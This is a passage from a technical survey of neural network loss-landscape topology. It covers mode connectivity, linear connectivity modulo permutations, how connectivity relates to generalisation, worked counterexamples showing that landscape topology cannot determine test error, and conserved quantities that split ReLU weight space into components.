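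The straight lines pass through networks that do little or no better than guessing in three of the four cases, whereas networks on the curves perform similarly to those at the endpoints. The method also worked for a recurrent network that predicts the next word in a text. Its test perplexity (lower is better) was about 79 at the endpoints, and peaked at 615.7 on the straight line and 84.0 on the curve.

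The networks along these paths make different predictions, so they are not just rescaled copies of one network. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of 50 networks along a path between two ResNet-164s and got an error of 21.03% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.0% for the two endpoints combined. If the networks in between had computed the same functions as the endpoints, adding them would not have lowered the error in this way.

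The Wide ResNet chain is a warning about reading too much into a low training loss. Every network they measured on it classified all the training images correctly, yet the test error reached 10.38%, more than twice that of the endpoints. (This is one chain, and the Bézier curve between the same endpoints has no such peak.)

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found low-loss paths using a method from chemistry called the nudged elastic band. The method starts with a chain of points on the straight line between two minima. Each point moves downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so it can't slide into one of the minima. The algorithm keeps the points evenly spaced and adds new ones wherever the loss between neighbours is much higher than expected. It can still settle on a poor path, so Draxler and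 colleagues trained ten networks per architecture and replaced bad direct paths with detours through other minima.

For the best network tested, a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.0005 at the minima and 0.0026 at the highest point of the paths. This is about a fivefold rise, but it is tiny compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3. Test error rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Training loss rose by more for small networks and harder data. It went from 0.54 to 0.64 for a narrow network with one convolutional layer, and from 0.043 to 0.298 for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100.

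*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) showed that multi-dimensional regions of low loss, not only single paths, can connect many independently trained networks.

### What a path proves, and what a failed search doesn't

Suppose a path from A to B has a highest loss of m. Then A and B are in the same connected component of the sublevel set at m, and at every level above it. This inference is sound, and it is a topological statement about networks of practical size. (Strictly, researchers measure the loss at finitely many points, 121 per curve for Garipov and colleagues, and assume that nothing dramatic happens between them.)

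The path gives no information about levels below m. For the DenseNets, typical pairs of minima share a component at about 0.0026, but they could be in separate components at 0.001. The path also gives no information about unsampled weights. Draxler and colleagues concluded that the minima "form one single connected component", which is a reasonable conjecture about the minima that SGD finds. But ten minima per architecture can't establish that the whole sublevel set is connected, since it may include isolated pieces that training never visits. A path also gives no information about holes in the component.

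Failing to find a low-loss path is much weaker evidence than finding one, because each search gives only an upper limit on the true barrier, and a better search might lower it. According to Garipov and colleagues, Freeman and Bruna's 2016 path-finding method struggled to keep test accuracy at even 80% between AlexNets on CIFAR-10. Two years later, better methods found nearly flat paths between much deeper networks on the same data. Proving that no low-loss path exists requires an argument that covers all paths, such as the earlier one in which every path has to pass through a matrix with determinant zero.

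Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, proved that for any width there is a dataset on which a ReLU network with one hidden layer has global minima that no path of minimal loss connects. A network with only two hidden neurons generated the labels, so the wider network has far more capacity than it needs. This does not contradict the theorems about very wide networks, because the dataset depends on the width. But it means that over-parameterisation alone can't explain mode connectivity. The explanation must also depend on which minima training finds.

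### Spare capacity as an explanation

Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed that trained networks are connected because they are robust to losing neurons. They call a solution ε-dropout stable if one can switch off at least half the neurons in its hidden layers and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than ε. (The full definition requires this for the last hidden layer alone, for the last two, and so on down to the first.) They proved that any two such solutions are joined by a path whose loss never exceeds the higher of their losses by more than ε.

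For one hidden layer, the path uses the spare-neuron argument from the theorems on wide networks:

1. Gradually reduce the outgoing weights of half of A's neurons to zero, while rescaling the others. The loss never rises more than ε above A's loss.
2. Turn these idle neurons into copies of the half of B's neurons that B can manage with.
3. Gradually move the output from A's half to B's half.
4. Put B's neurons in their original order, using the idle ones as temporary space, and then reverse step 1 for B.

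The spare neurons here come from redundancy in the trained solution, so the width no longer has to exceed the number of examples. The number of straight segments in the path grows in proportion to the network's depth. Under the stronger assumption that noise inside the network has little effect on later layers, ten segments are enough at any depth. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same argument, that dropout stability implies connectivity, for the solutions that SGD finds.

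Kuditipudi and colleagues checked the assumption of dropout stability on real networks. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were fairly dropout stable even without dropout during training. They also connected two VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout. On the straight line between them, the loss reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%, while on the constructed path the loss stayed fairly low.

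Robustness to noise could confound the link between connectivity and generalisation. Kuditipudi and colleagues took their noise-stability measures from earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who had used them to show that noise-stable networks tend to generalise well. If robustness leads to both low-loss paths and good predictions, connectivity will correlate with test accuracy without causing it.

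### Straight paths and reordered neurons

Some pairs of networks don't need a curve. The usual measure of how far a straight path rises comes from Entezari and colleagues in 2021, and Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, give it as

B(w₁, w₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αL(w₁) − (1 − α)L(w₂) ]

B is the largest amount by which the loss on the line between two networks exceeds a linear interpolation between their losses. The networks are linearly connected if B is close to zero.

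This straight-line barrier depends on the choice of coordinates, so it is not a topological property. The weights (1, 6) and (6, 1) compute the same function and lie in the same component of the zero-loss set, yet the straight-line barrier between them is about 39. If we use log u and log v as coordinates instead of u and v, the curve uv = 6 becomes a straight line and the barrier is zero. A low value of B shows that two networks share a component, since a straight line is a path, but two networks with a high B may still be joined by a different low-loss path.

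Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when error stays low along a straight path between two trained networks. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order of examples and different random changes to the images. They then measured error along the line between the trained copies, and counted a rise of under 2 percentage points as no barrier.

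When the copies were made before any training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, a LeNet on MNIST. The barrier disappeared if the copies shared a short period of early training. This took 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% for a VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, it took 20% for a ResNet-50 and 16% for an Inception-v3, measured by test error. Giving every pair of copies the full training time on CIFAR-10 made no visible difference, so the barrier did not disappear because later copies had less time to drift apart.

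Frankle and colleagues expected curved low-loss paths to connect all these networks, including those with large loss barriers on the straight line between them. So their results describe geometry within what is probably a single connected low-loss region.

They also pruned networks, removing most of the weights and retraining the rest from their original starting values. The sparsest subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when their copies were linearly connected. Pruning a standard ResNet-20 to 16.8% of its weights lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, while versions trained with a lower or gradually increasing learning rate lost almost no accuracy. However, the learning rate affects both training noise and accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show that the barrier caused the loss of accuracy. *Model Merging* (2026) still treats this as the standard account of linear connectivity.

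Independently trained networks may be separated by a loss barrier only because their neurons are in a different order. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for sufficiently wide networks, reordering the neurons of one network removes the straight-line barrier between almost any two SGD solutions. To test this for networks A and B, one looks for a permutation π of the neurons in each hidden layer of B such that π(B) is linearly connected to A (*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, 2023). *Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth and colleagues, gives three algorithms for finding π. These algorithms connected large, independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier, in seconds to minutes, but straight paths between thin networks "remain elusive".

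*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak and a strong version of the conjecture. In the weak version, a network can need a different permutation for each network it is paired with. In the strong version, a single permutation of each network lines it up with all the others at once, which would put them all in one shared basin. Evidence from pairs supports only the weak version. The difference matters in practice when merging many networks. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that *Git Re-Basin*'s procedure for doing this aligns each network to the average of the others, which may itself have a high loss.

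A straight low-loss path from A to π(B) shows that those two points share a component, but A and B may still be in different components, because B and π(B) are different points in weight space. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) gives the example of linear networks with two invertible square weight matrices. Their zero-loss set has two pieces, one for each sign of the first matrix's determinant, like the two branches of the hyperbola uv = 6. Swapping two hidden neurons moves a network to the other piece. Any two solutions can therefore be connected after suitably permuting the hidden neurons of one, but not always without a permutation. Solutions in both pieces compute the same function, so the split makes no difference to test error.

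### Connectivity and test accuracy

The strongest evidence that connectivity goes with generalisation comes from *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021), for which Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained thousands of networks under systematically varied conditions. In the main experiment, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and varied network width and batch size (smaller batches make SGD noisier), with five runs per combination. In other experiments, they varied the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the number of training examples and the share of wrong labels, and used other image datasets, other architectures and a translation task.

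For each setting they measured three things besides accuracy. The Hessian gave the local curvature. The similarity of the outputs of separately trained networks came from an index called CKA. For connectivity, they found a Bézier curve between two trained networks using the method of Garipov and colleagues, and calculated

mc = ½(L(w₁) + L(w₂)) − L(γ(t*))

where γ(t*) is the point on the curve whose loss differs most from the average of the two ends. They mostly used the percentage of training errors for L, so mc runs from −100 to 100. A negative value means the curve crosses a barrier. A value near zero means it is flat. A positive value means that the curve passes through networks much better than its ends, so training stopped too early or was too noisy. They sorted the results into phases:

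| Phase | Training loss | Curvature | Connectivity | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | Sharp | Negative | Not used to define the phase |
| II | High | Sharp | Positive | Not used to define the phase |
| III | Low | Flat | Negative | Not used to define the phase |
| IV-A | Low | Flat | Near zero | Lower |
| IV-B | Low | Flat | Near zero | Higher |

Test accuracy was highest in phase IV-B. The comparison between phases III and IV-A is the most useful for the question of topology, because they had almost the same curvature but differed in connectivity. The better-connected networks were more accurate. Yang and colleagues claimed that test accuracy is best when the landscape is well connected, the trained networks are similar to each other, and training ends in a flat region. They reported that this pattern held across all their datasets and architectures.

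The experiment with wrong labels supports connectivity more directly. As Yang and colleagues replaced more of the labels, connectivity got worse, while the Hessian, which measures curvature, hardly changed once the training loss was small.

However, when Yang and colleagues increased the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images, test accuracy went up and connectivity went down. Someone using connectivity alone to predict which networks generalise better would have picked the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that larger networks are needed to keep the landscape connected as the data grow. Output similarity did rise with accuracy, but it compares networks' predictions and isn't a property of the landscape's shape. It is also partly a consequence of accuracy, since two classifiers that are each right on 85% of images must agree on at least 70% of them.

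Connectivity may measure how much spare capacity a network has left after fitting its data, which would fit both experiments. Wrong labels and extra examples both use up capacity, and extra width adds to it. Accuracy falls with wrong labels but rises with extra examples, so whether it rises or falls with connectivity depends on which of these changes. The theorems on wide networks also fit this account. Once a network is wide enough, its sublevel sets are connected whatever the labels are, so the difference that Yang and colleagues saw between cleaner and noisier labels can't persist at every width.

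These results are correlations, because width, batch size and label quality can all affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to paths. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of earlier findings about sharpness, and it applies to connectivity too. A negative mc means only that one search, restricted to simple curves, did not find a flat path. In Yang and colleagues' translation experiments, for example, Transformers (the architecture behind current language models) stayed poorly connected up to an embedding size of 512, the largest reported. There could be a real barrier between these networks, or a flat path with a more complicated shape.

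Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, instead varied the training algorithm, comparing SGD with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature to choose its steps and uses all the training data at each step. They trained four small networks on MNIST: a fully connected classifier, a convolutional one, a recurrent one, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. For each network and algorithm, they started from 75 random initialisations and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They also saved each run's weights from the point where its test loss was lowest, a form of early stopping.

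To find paths, they added ten sine waves to the straight line and adjusted the size and direction of each wave to lower the loss. They did this for 300 random pairs of solutions from each set and recorded the highest loss on each path. In the three classifiers, but not in the autoencoder, paths between SGD solutions peaked at lower losses than paths between L-BFGS solutions. L-BFGS also reached much lower training losses, and in the classifiers it overfitted badly if it ran to the end.

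Yu and Morozov connect the lower barriers between SGD solutions with SGD's better generalisation, but some of their results count against this. With early stopping, SGD and L-BFGS had similar test losses, but the barriers between L-BFGS solutions were still higher. Letting L-BFGS continue until it overfitted raised the barriers in only two of the four networks. If high barriers went with poor generalisation, one would expect the barriers to differ less when test losses were similar, and to rise clearly with overfitting in every classifier. The L-BFGS solutions were also farther apart in weight space, and a search limited to ten waves may do worse over longer distances.

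### Connected networks that behave differently

Test accuracy on familiar data can hide differences in what networks have learned. To test for such differences, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a shortcut to CIFAR-10, a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position in each image depended on the correct label. A ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while a second ResNet-18, trained without boxes, learned to use the object itself. When the box was moved to a random position, the first network's accuracy fell substantially and the second's did not change.

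Lubana and colleagues easily found quadratic curves of low loss between the two kinds of network. On images with the box in its usual place, both networks therefore belong to the same component of a low sublevel set, although only one has learned to recognise objects. The loss did not stay low along straight paths, even after the researchers permuted the neurons to align the networks. Performance on the altered images dropped along the curves, so the networks along them switch from one strategy to the other. The researchers argue that if two networks have a loss barrier on the straight line between them even after accounting for symmetries, they must rely on different features of the input.

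Juneja and colleagues found something similar in language models without planting a shortcut. They studied copies of BERT, a Transformer already trained on large amounts of text, after further training on specific tasks. The copies for each task differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. In one task, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the sentences share words. But this shortcut fails on "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", and a test set called HANS collects pairs like these.

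Juneja and colleagues took the five models with the highest accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five with the lowest. Straight paths between models in the same group had little or no barrier, but paths between models in different groups had large ones. These barriers were in the loss on ordinary MNLI validation examples, so one could detect them without HANS.

They then measured the "convexity gap" between every pair of models, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the straight line between them, and used these gaps to sort the models into two clusters. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on HANS much better than sharpness did. The same approach worked for models trained to recognise duplicate questions. During training, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved to the one that generalised better, while models near the centre of the worse cluster became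 more firmly settled in it.

This is good evidence that straight-line barriers carry information about generalisation. They indicate which cluster a model belongs to, but a model's being well connected doesn't show that it generalises well, because the models that relied on word overlap were linearly connected to each other, just as the better models were. With only the barriers, one could sort the models into two groups but would need test data to tell which group is better. The barriers also don't show that the clusters are separate components, since curved paths may well connect them. Juneja and colleagues note that the clusters also differ in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, so the split isn't limited to unusual sentences.

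Linear connectivity doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained groups of networks that shared their early training and then split, as in the experiments of Frankle and colleagues. When the split came late enough, networks in the region between the trained networks were more accurate than the trained networks. But where training accuracy was below 100%, the trained networks in a group all got the same examples right substantially less often than their individual accuracy would suggest, so they were making different mistakes. Networks from separate groups agreed even less.

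Yunis also studied what linearly connected networks have in common, in experiments that included Transformers trained on text. As the straight-line barrier disappeared, the networks came to share a few top singular vectors, which are the input and output directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. Networks with no shared early training had neither these directions in common nor a low-loss straight path between them, even when they saw the later examples in the same order. On this evidence, a low straight-line barrier is largely a sign of shared training history.

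## Can topology alone tell a solution that generalises from one that does not?

In the experiments on connected networks, connectivity correlated with test accuracy, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. Better measurements might make these results more consistent, but they would not settle whether any topological property could by itself determine how well a network generalises.

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, credited the characteristics of the loss landscape with good generalisation, but they meant the volume of basins, which is geometric rather than topological. Tamim (2025), in *Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics*, goes further and writes, "We prove that homotopy classes of optimization paths determine generalization capacity". (Two paths are homotopic if one can be continuously deformed into the other while their ends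 stay fixed.) The paper contains no such proof, only a conjecture about two training runs that end at the same weights, and such runs have the same test error whatever paths they took. Tamim also reports that a topological measure of the landscape predicts the generalisation gap, with an R² of 0.82. But the paper's code for this measure analyses the shape of a cloud of random perturbations and never uses the loss values, so its output contains no information about the landscape.

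### The claim in four premises

A more careful version of the claim needs four premises:

1. The training data and the architecture give the loss landscape a definite topology.
2. Solutions that generalise well differ topologically from solutions that fit the training data equally well but generalise badly.
3. The topology leads training to the good solutions.
4. If two tasks produce the same landscape, the same weights have the same test error in both.

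The first claim is true because the data and the architecture determine the loss at every weight setting, and therefore its sublevel sets. The other three are false in a model with two weights.

### A counterexample with two weights

Take a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The true weights are (1, 0), so the correct answer is always x₁. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. With squared loss, the training loss is

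L(w) = (w₁ − 1)²

The zero-loss set is the line of points (1, t) for any real number t. At a level c above zero, the sublevel set is a strip of width 2√c around this line. Each of these sets is connected and has no holes, so b₀ = 1 and the other Betti numbers are 0 at every level. The loss barcode is the single bar [0, ∞).

Suppose the two coordinates of each test input are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. At (1, t), the model's prediction is wrong by t·x₂, so the test loss is the average of t²x₂², which is t². The test loss is therefore 0 at (1, 0) and 100 at (1, 10). A model that always predicts zero would have a test loss of 1.

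No topological measure of the loss landscape can distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 10). Adding a constant to w₂ never changes the loss, and a suitable constant moves any solution to any other. The landscape therefore has the same topological properties around both solutions. The shift also preserves distances and curvature, so flatness can't distinguish them either.

Nor does the landscape lead training to the good solution. Its slope in the w₂ direction is zero everywhere, so gradient descent never changes w₂. After k steps from (a, b) with learning rate η, the weights are

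(1 + (1 − 2η)ᵏ(a − 1), b)

For any η between 0 and 1, these approach (1, b), where the test loss is b². Descent always reaches zero training loss, but how well the model generalises depends on the starting point. More generally, gradient flow in linear regression ends at the point of the zero-loss set closest to where it started, as Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) recall in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*.

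If the true weights are instead (1, 5), the correct answer is x₁ + 5x₂. The correct label for the input (1, 0) is still 1, so the training example and the landscape are unchanged. But the test loss at (1, t) is now (t − 5)².

| Solution | Training loss | Test loss, true weights (1, 0) | Test loss, true weights (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| (1, 5) | 0 | 25 | 0 |
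| (1, 10) | 0 | 100 | 25 |

The test loss differs between the two tasks at every solution except (1, 2.5). Any formula that calculates test loss from the training landscape must give the same number for (1, 0) in both tasks. The actual test losses there are 0 and 25, so the formula is wrong by at least 12.5 in one of them. This limit applies to every property of the training landscape, topological or geometric. Predicting test error from the landscape also requires an assumption that links the training data to new data.

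The same holds if the training input is drawn from the same normal distribution as the test inputs instead of being chosen by hand. The zero-loss set is then a line at right angles to that input, passing through the true weights, and a solution at distance s from the true weights has a test loss of s². Moving the true weights along the line still leaves the landscape unchanged. The problem remains with more training examples as long as the weights outnumber them, because some directions in weight space still have no effect on the training loss.

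### Better and worse solutions on one connected set

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can favour some solutions over others. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) demonstrates this with almost the same model. The only training example is the sum 1 + 1 = 2, so the zero-loss set is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the true weights are (1, 1). Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the model along the line to roughly (1, 1), where it can add any two numbers. On standard normal inputs, the test loss falls from about 2 to almost 0 while the training loss stays close to zero.

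This is a small instance of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and starts to generalise only much later. Boursier and colleagues proved that, for smooth losses and under some conditions on the landscape, training with very little weight decay has two phases. Gradient flow first reaches a connected manifold of minima, much as it would without weight decay. It then drifts slowly along the manifold in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. In one experiment, a model had to fill in a 20 by 20 table of numbers from half of its entries. It soon fitted the known entries but got the missing ones wrong, and it drifted to the correct table only much later.

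In the theorem, the early and late solutions lie on the same connected manifold, so they can't be distinguished by counting components. Boursier and colleagues also point out that they make no statistical assumptions, and that their result does not by itself imply that the late solution has a lower test loss. If the true weights in Musat's model had been (0, 2), the training example would be the same, but weight decay would move the model away from those weights, and the test loss would rise from about 0 to about 2.

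### A theorem about all such estimates

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a much more general result in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. It covers any method that estimates a classifier's true error from the training set and the trained classifier. The theorem uses the VC dimension d of a class of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If there are at most d/2 training examples, no such method can reliably estimate the true error to within about 1/8 for all data distributions and all training algorithms. In one of the two cases in the proof, the failures cover about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

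The training set and the architecture determine the topology of the whole landscape, so the method, which already has both, gains no information from the topology. The theorem therefore rules out a universal topological estimate of test error. It doesn't rule out an estimate for particular kinds of data, because the proof allows any relation between inputs and labels, including random labels on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for over-parameterised networks state which distributions or algorithms it is for. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much the theorem matters for existing bounds.

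### Bad solutions that SGD reaches

A linear model with one example is a long way from an image classifier. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that standard networks can also end up at bad solutions with perfect training accuracy. They prepared a bad starting point as follows:

1. Make several copies of each training image, blank out a random set of pixels in each copy, and give every copy a random label.
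2. Train the network on these copies until it has memorised them.
3. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their correct labels.

For comparison, they also trained networks from ordinary random starting points, using four architectures and four image datasets, with five runs of each setup. The table gives the average test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Plain SGD means SGD with no momentum, no penalty on large weights and no data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped images).

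| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| SGD with a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| SGD with momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SGD with data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| All three together | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was 100%, or within 0.01 points of it, in every case. With plain SGD, the bad start lowered test accuracy by 28.8 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels, the landscapes differed because the final labels did. Here, both plain SGD runs ended on the same landscape, with the same network, images and labels, so no property of the landscape as a whole can explain the difference in their test accuracy.

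A topological property of the individual solutions might still distinguish those that generalise from those that do not. Liu and colleagues did not look for a low-loss path between the good and bad solutions, so these could lie in separate components of the region where the loss is below some low level. But the earlier results give little reason to expect that separate components explain the difference in generalisation, since Lubana and colleagues easily found low-loss curves between networks that relied on different features.

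The momentum row shows that the algorithm matters too. Momentum makes each step depend partly on previous steps, but it doesn't change the training loss or, therefore, the landscape. From the same kind of bad start, adding momentum raised test accuracy from 56.0% to 89.0%. The other two methods are harder to interpret because both change the loss that SGD minimises, and therefore the landscape.

From the bad start, plain SGD moved the weights by about 20% of their final size, compared with about 95% from a random start. It began with a network that had memorised noise and changed it just enough to fit the correct labels. This resembles the linear model, where gradient descent stops at the nearest solution and keeps any error the starting point had in the other direction.

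A network can reach a bad solution without first being trained on random labels. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) trained two-layer networks on three image datasets and changed only the size of the first layer's random starting weights. With a sine activation, larger starting weights reduced test accuracy almost to the level of guessing, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop was smaller with ReLU. Similarly, if b in the linear model comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the model's average test loss is σ², so larger starting weights lead to worse generalisation on the same landscape.

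Too little data has a similar effect. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compares networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of the MNIST digits. All three fit the 1% sample, so all are solutions on its landscape, but those trained on more data have higher test accuracy. Training on the small sample alone never reached solutions as good as these, so their existence on that landscape was not enough for training to find them.

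### Two weaker claims

The best reply is that topology need not identify the solutions that generalise on every conceivable task. Photographs and text have structure, and people rarely start training from weights that have memorised random labels. Topology could still reliably indicate generalisation under normal conditions, and it could also determine which solutions training reaches.

Gastpar and colleagues note that measures of sharpness, which cannot work for all algorithms, might still be good estimators for SGD from a random start. The same could be true of topology. To show this, one would have to say which data and training methods the claim covers, then show that the topological measure predicts test error within that range. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) found that, in two of the combinations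 of network and data they tried, a topological measure of the training path failed to single out networks with bad starts like those of Liu and colleagues. One can exclude such starts from the claim, but then the choice of start is part of the explanation.

The idea that the landscape steers training has some experimental support. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with 13 different optimisation methods, two of which did not use gradients. With every method, the network generalised far better than a linear model that had about as many weights as their ResNet-18 and reached only 49% test accuracy. Huang and colleagues concluded that this was due in large part to the geometry of the loss, not to the choice of optimiser alone. They were again referring to volume, so this is not evidence for topology.

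A topological explanation would have to show that separate components, or the barriers between them, confine training to solutions that generalise well. Topology can restrict where training goes. In the earlier model that predicts u·v·x, gradient flow from two positive weights always ends on the positive branch of the hyperbola uv = 6. But both branches make the same predictions. The explanation would need a case where solutions on either side of a barrier generalise differently and typical starting points are on the better side. It would also have to explain why momentum makes so much difference when the landscape is unchanged.

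Some recent theory accounts for the training algorithm. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes bounds that cover only the weights reached during training instead of all of weight space. Those weights depend on the dataset, the optimiser and settings such as the learning rate.

### Three standards for an explanation

An explanation of generalisation should distinguish solutions that generalise from those that don't, even when their training loss is equal. A property of the whole landscape can't do this because it is the same for every solution. The explanation needs a property of individual solutions, such as the length of a minimum's bar in the loss barcode, and that property has to differ between the two groups.

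The explanation should also predict results beyond the settings used to find it. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should be judged by where it does worst, because a good average can hide serious failures. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying width, depth, learning rate and the amount of data. They then tested whether 24 proposed measures could predict which of two networks had the larger generalisation gap, using more than 1.6 million pairs. Some measures did well on average, but every measure was wrong every time for at least one change of settings.

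Predicting generalisation is not enough to explain it, though. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that error on held-out data is an excellent estimate of a network's performance but doesn't explain why the network performs that way.

Finally, changing the property should change generalisation when other factors stay fixed. This is the hardest standard for topology to meet, because the usual ways of changing a landscape, such as adding neurons or replacing labels, also change capacity or the task. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) proposes a statistical substitute that tests whether a measure still helps predict generalisation once some of the training settings are known. If the learning rate affects both the measure and the generalisation gap, for example, their correlation may disappear among networks trained with the same learning rate. The test can't fix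 all the settings at once, because its score would then be undefined.

We can change the topology of the two-weight model's zero-loss set by changing the prediction to w₁²x₁ + w₂x₂, keeping the same training example and true weights (1, 0). The loss becomes (w₁² − 1)², so the zero-loss set splits into two lines, w₁ = 1 and w₁ = −1, with a barrier of height 1 between them. Gradient flow from (a, b), with a not zero, ends at (1, b) or (−1, b). The test loss is b² at both points, the same as when the zero-loss set was one piece.

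A measure that fails this standard can still be useful. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The size of its weights appears in a valid bound on its error, yet doubling the weights after training changes none of its classifications. The size of the weights is informative only because of how the algorithm set them. A topological measure could likewise predict generalisation well without causing it, but it would then need retesting whenever the training method changed.

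## Can the topology of weight space or of the trained weights decide performance?

Separate pieces of weight space can prevent training from reaching some functions. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino proved that such pieces exist for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. The pieces come from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, not from the loss surface, and the starting weights determine how many there are.

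### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Take one hidden neuron with a vector u of incoming weights and a single outgoing weight v. It adds v · max(0, u·x) to the network's output. Multiplying u by a positive number α and dividing v by α leaves the loss L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to α is zero. At α = 1, this gives

u · ∂L/∂u − v · ∂L/∂v = 0

Gradient flow changes u at the rate −∂L/∂u and v at the rate −∂L/∂v, so

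d/dt (|u|² − v²) = −2 (u · ∂L/∂u − v · ∂L/∂v) = 0

The quantity c = |u|² − v², the squared length of the incoming weights minus the square of the outgoing weight, therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. This holds for any data and any labels. (If the neuron has a bias, it counts as one more incoming weight.)

If c is negative, then v² = |u|² + |c|, which is at least |c|, so v can't pass through zero to change sign. For example, if c = −0.1, |v| is always at least 0.316. If c is positive, v can reach zero when |u|² = c, so its sign can change.

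The sign matters because a ReLU's output is never negative. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight can only raise the network's output, and one with a negative weight can only lower it. The signs made no difference in the earlier network that predicts u·v·x.

For a neuron with two inputs, the weights that satisfy |u|² − v² = c form a hyperboloid, which is one connected surface if c is positive and two separate sheets if c is negative, one with v above zero and one with v below. Each neuron's equation involves only its own weights, so the sign of v can be chosen independently for each neuron with negative c. With l such neurons, there are 2^l combinations of signs, and each corresponds to one connected component of the set to which the conserved quantities confine training. Two weight settings with the same signs are in the same component because one can shrink the incoming weights of each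 negative-c neuron to zero and then grow them to their new values, changing v to keep c constant.

Many of these components contain the same functions. Permuting the hidden neurons reorders the signs, and rescaling can then restore each neuron's value of c. Only the number of positive signs matters. It can be anything from 0 to l, so l + 1 distinct pieces remain. With 20 such neurons, this reduces 1,048,576 components to 21.

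Connectedness alone does not determine whether the sign can change. If c is zero, the two sheets touch where all of the neuron's weights are zero, so the set is connected. But Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino cite an earlier proof that gradient flow still can't change the sign.

### A network that cannot fit its target

Their example is a network with two hidden neurons and no biases that has to learn the function −(x₁ + x₂). The training data are 8,000 inputs with both coordinates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The target is negative for almost every input, so at least one outgoing weight must be negative.

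Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino used gradient descent with steps small enough to keep each c within 1% of its starting value. In one run, both neurons start with c = −0.1 and positive outgoing weights. Neither outgoing weight can change sign, so the network's output can never fall below zero. The best it can do is output zero everywhere, which gives an average squared error of about 7/6. In the other run, both outgoing weights also start positive, but the second neuron has c = +0.1. Its outgoing weight passes through zero and becomes negative, and the network learns the function.

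When both neurons have negative c, there are four components, and only the one with two positive signs lacks a solution. In the other three, at least one neuron can compute −(x₁ + x₂), and negative incoming weights can switch off a neuron with a positive sign.

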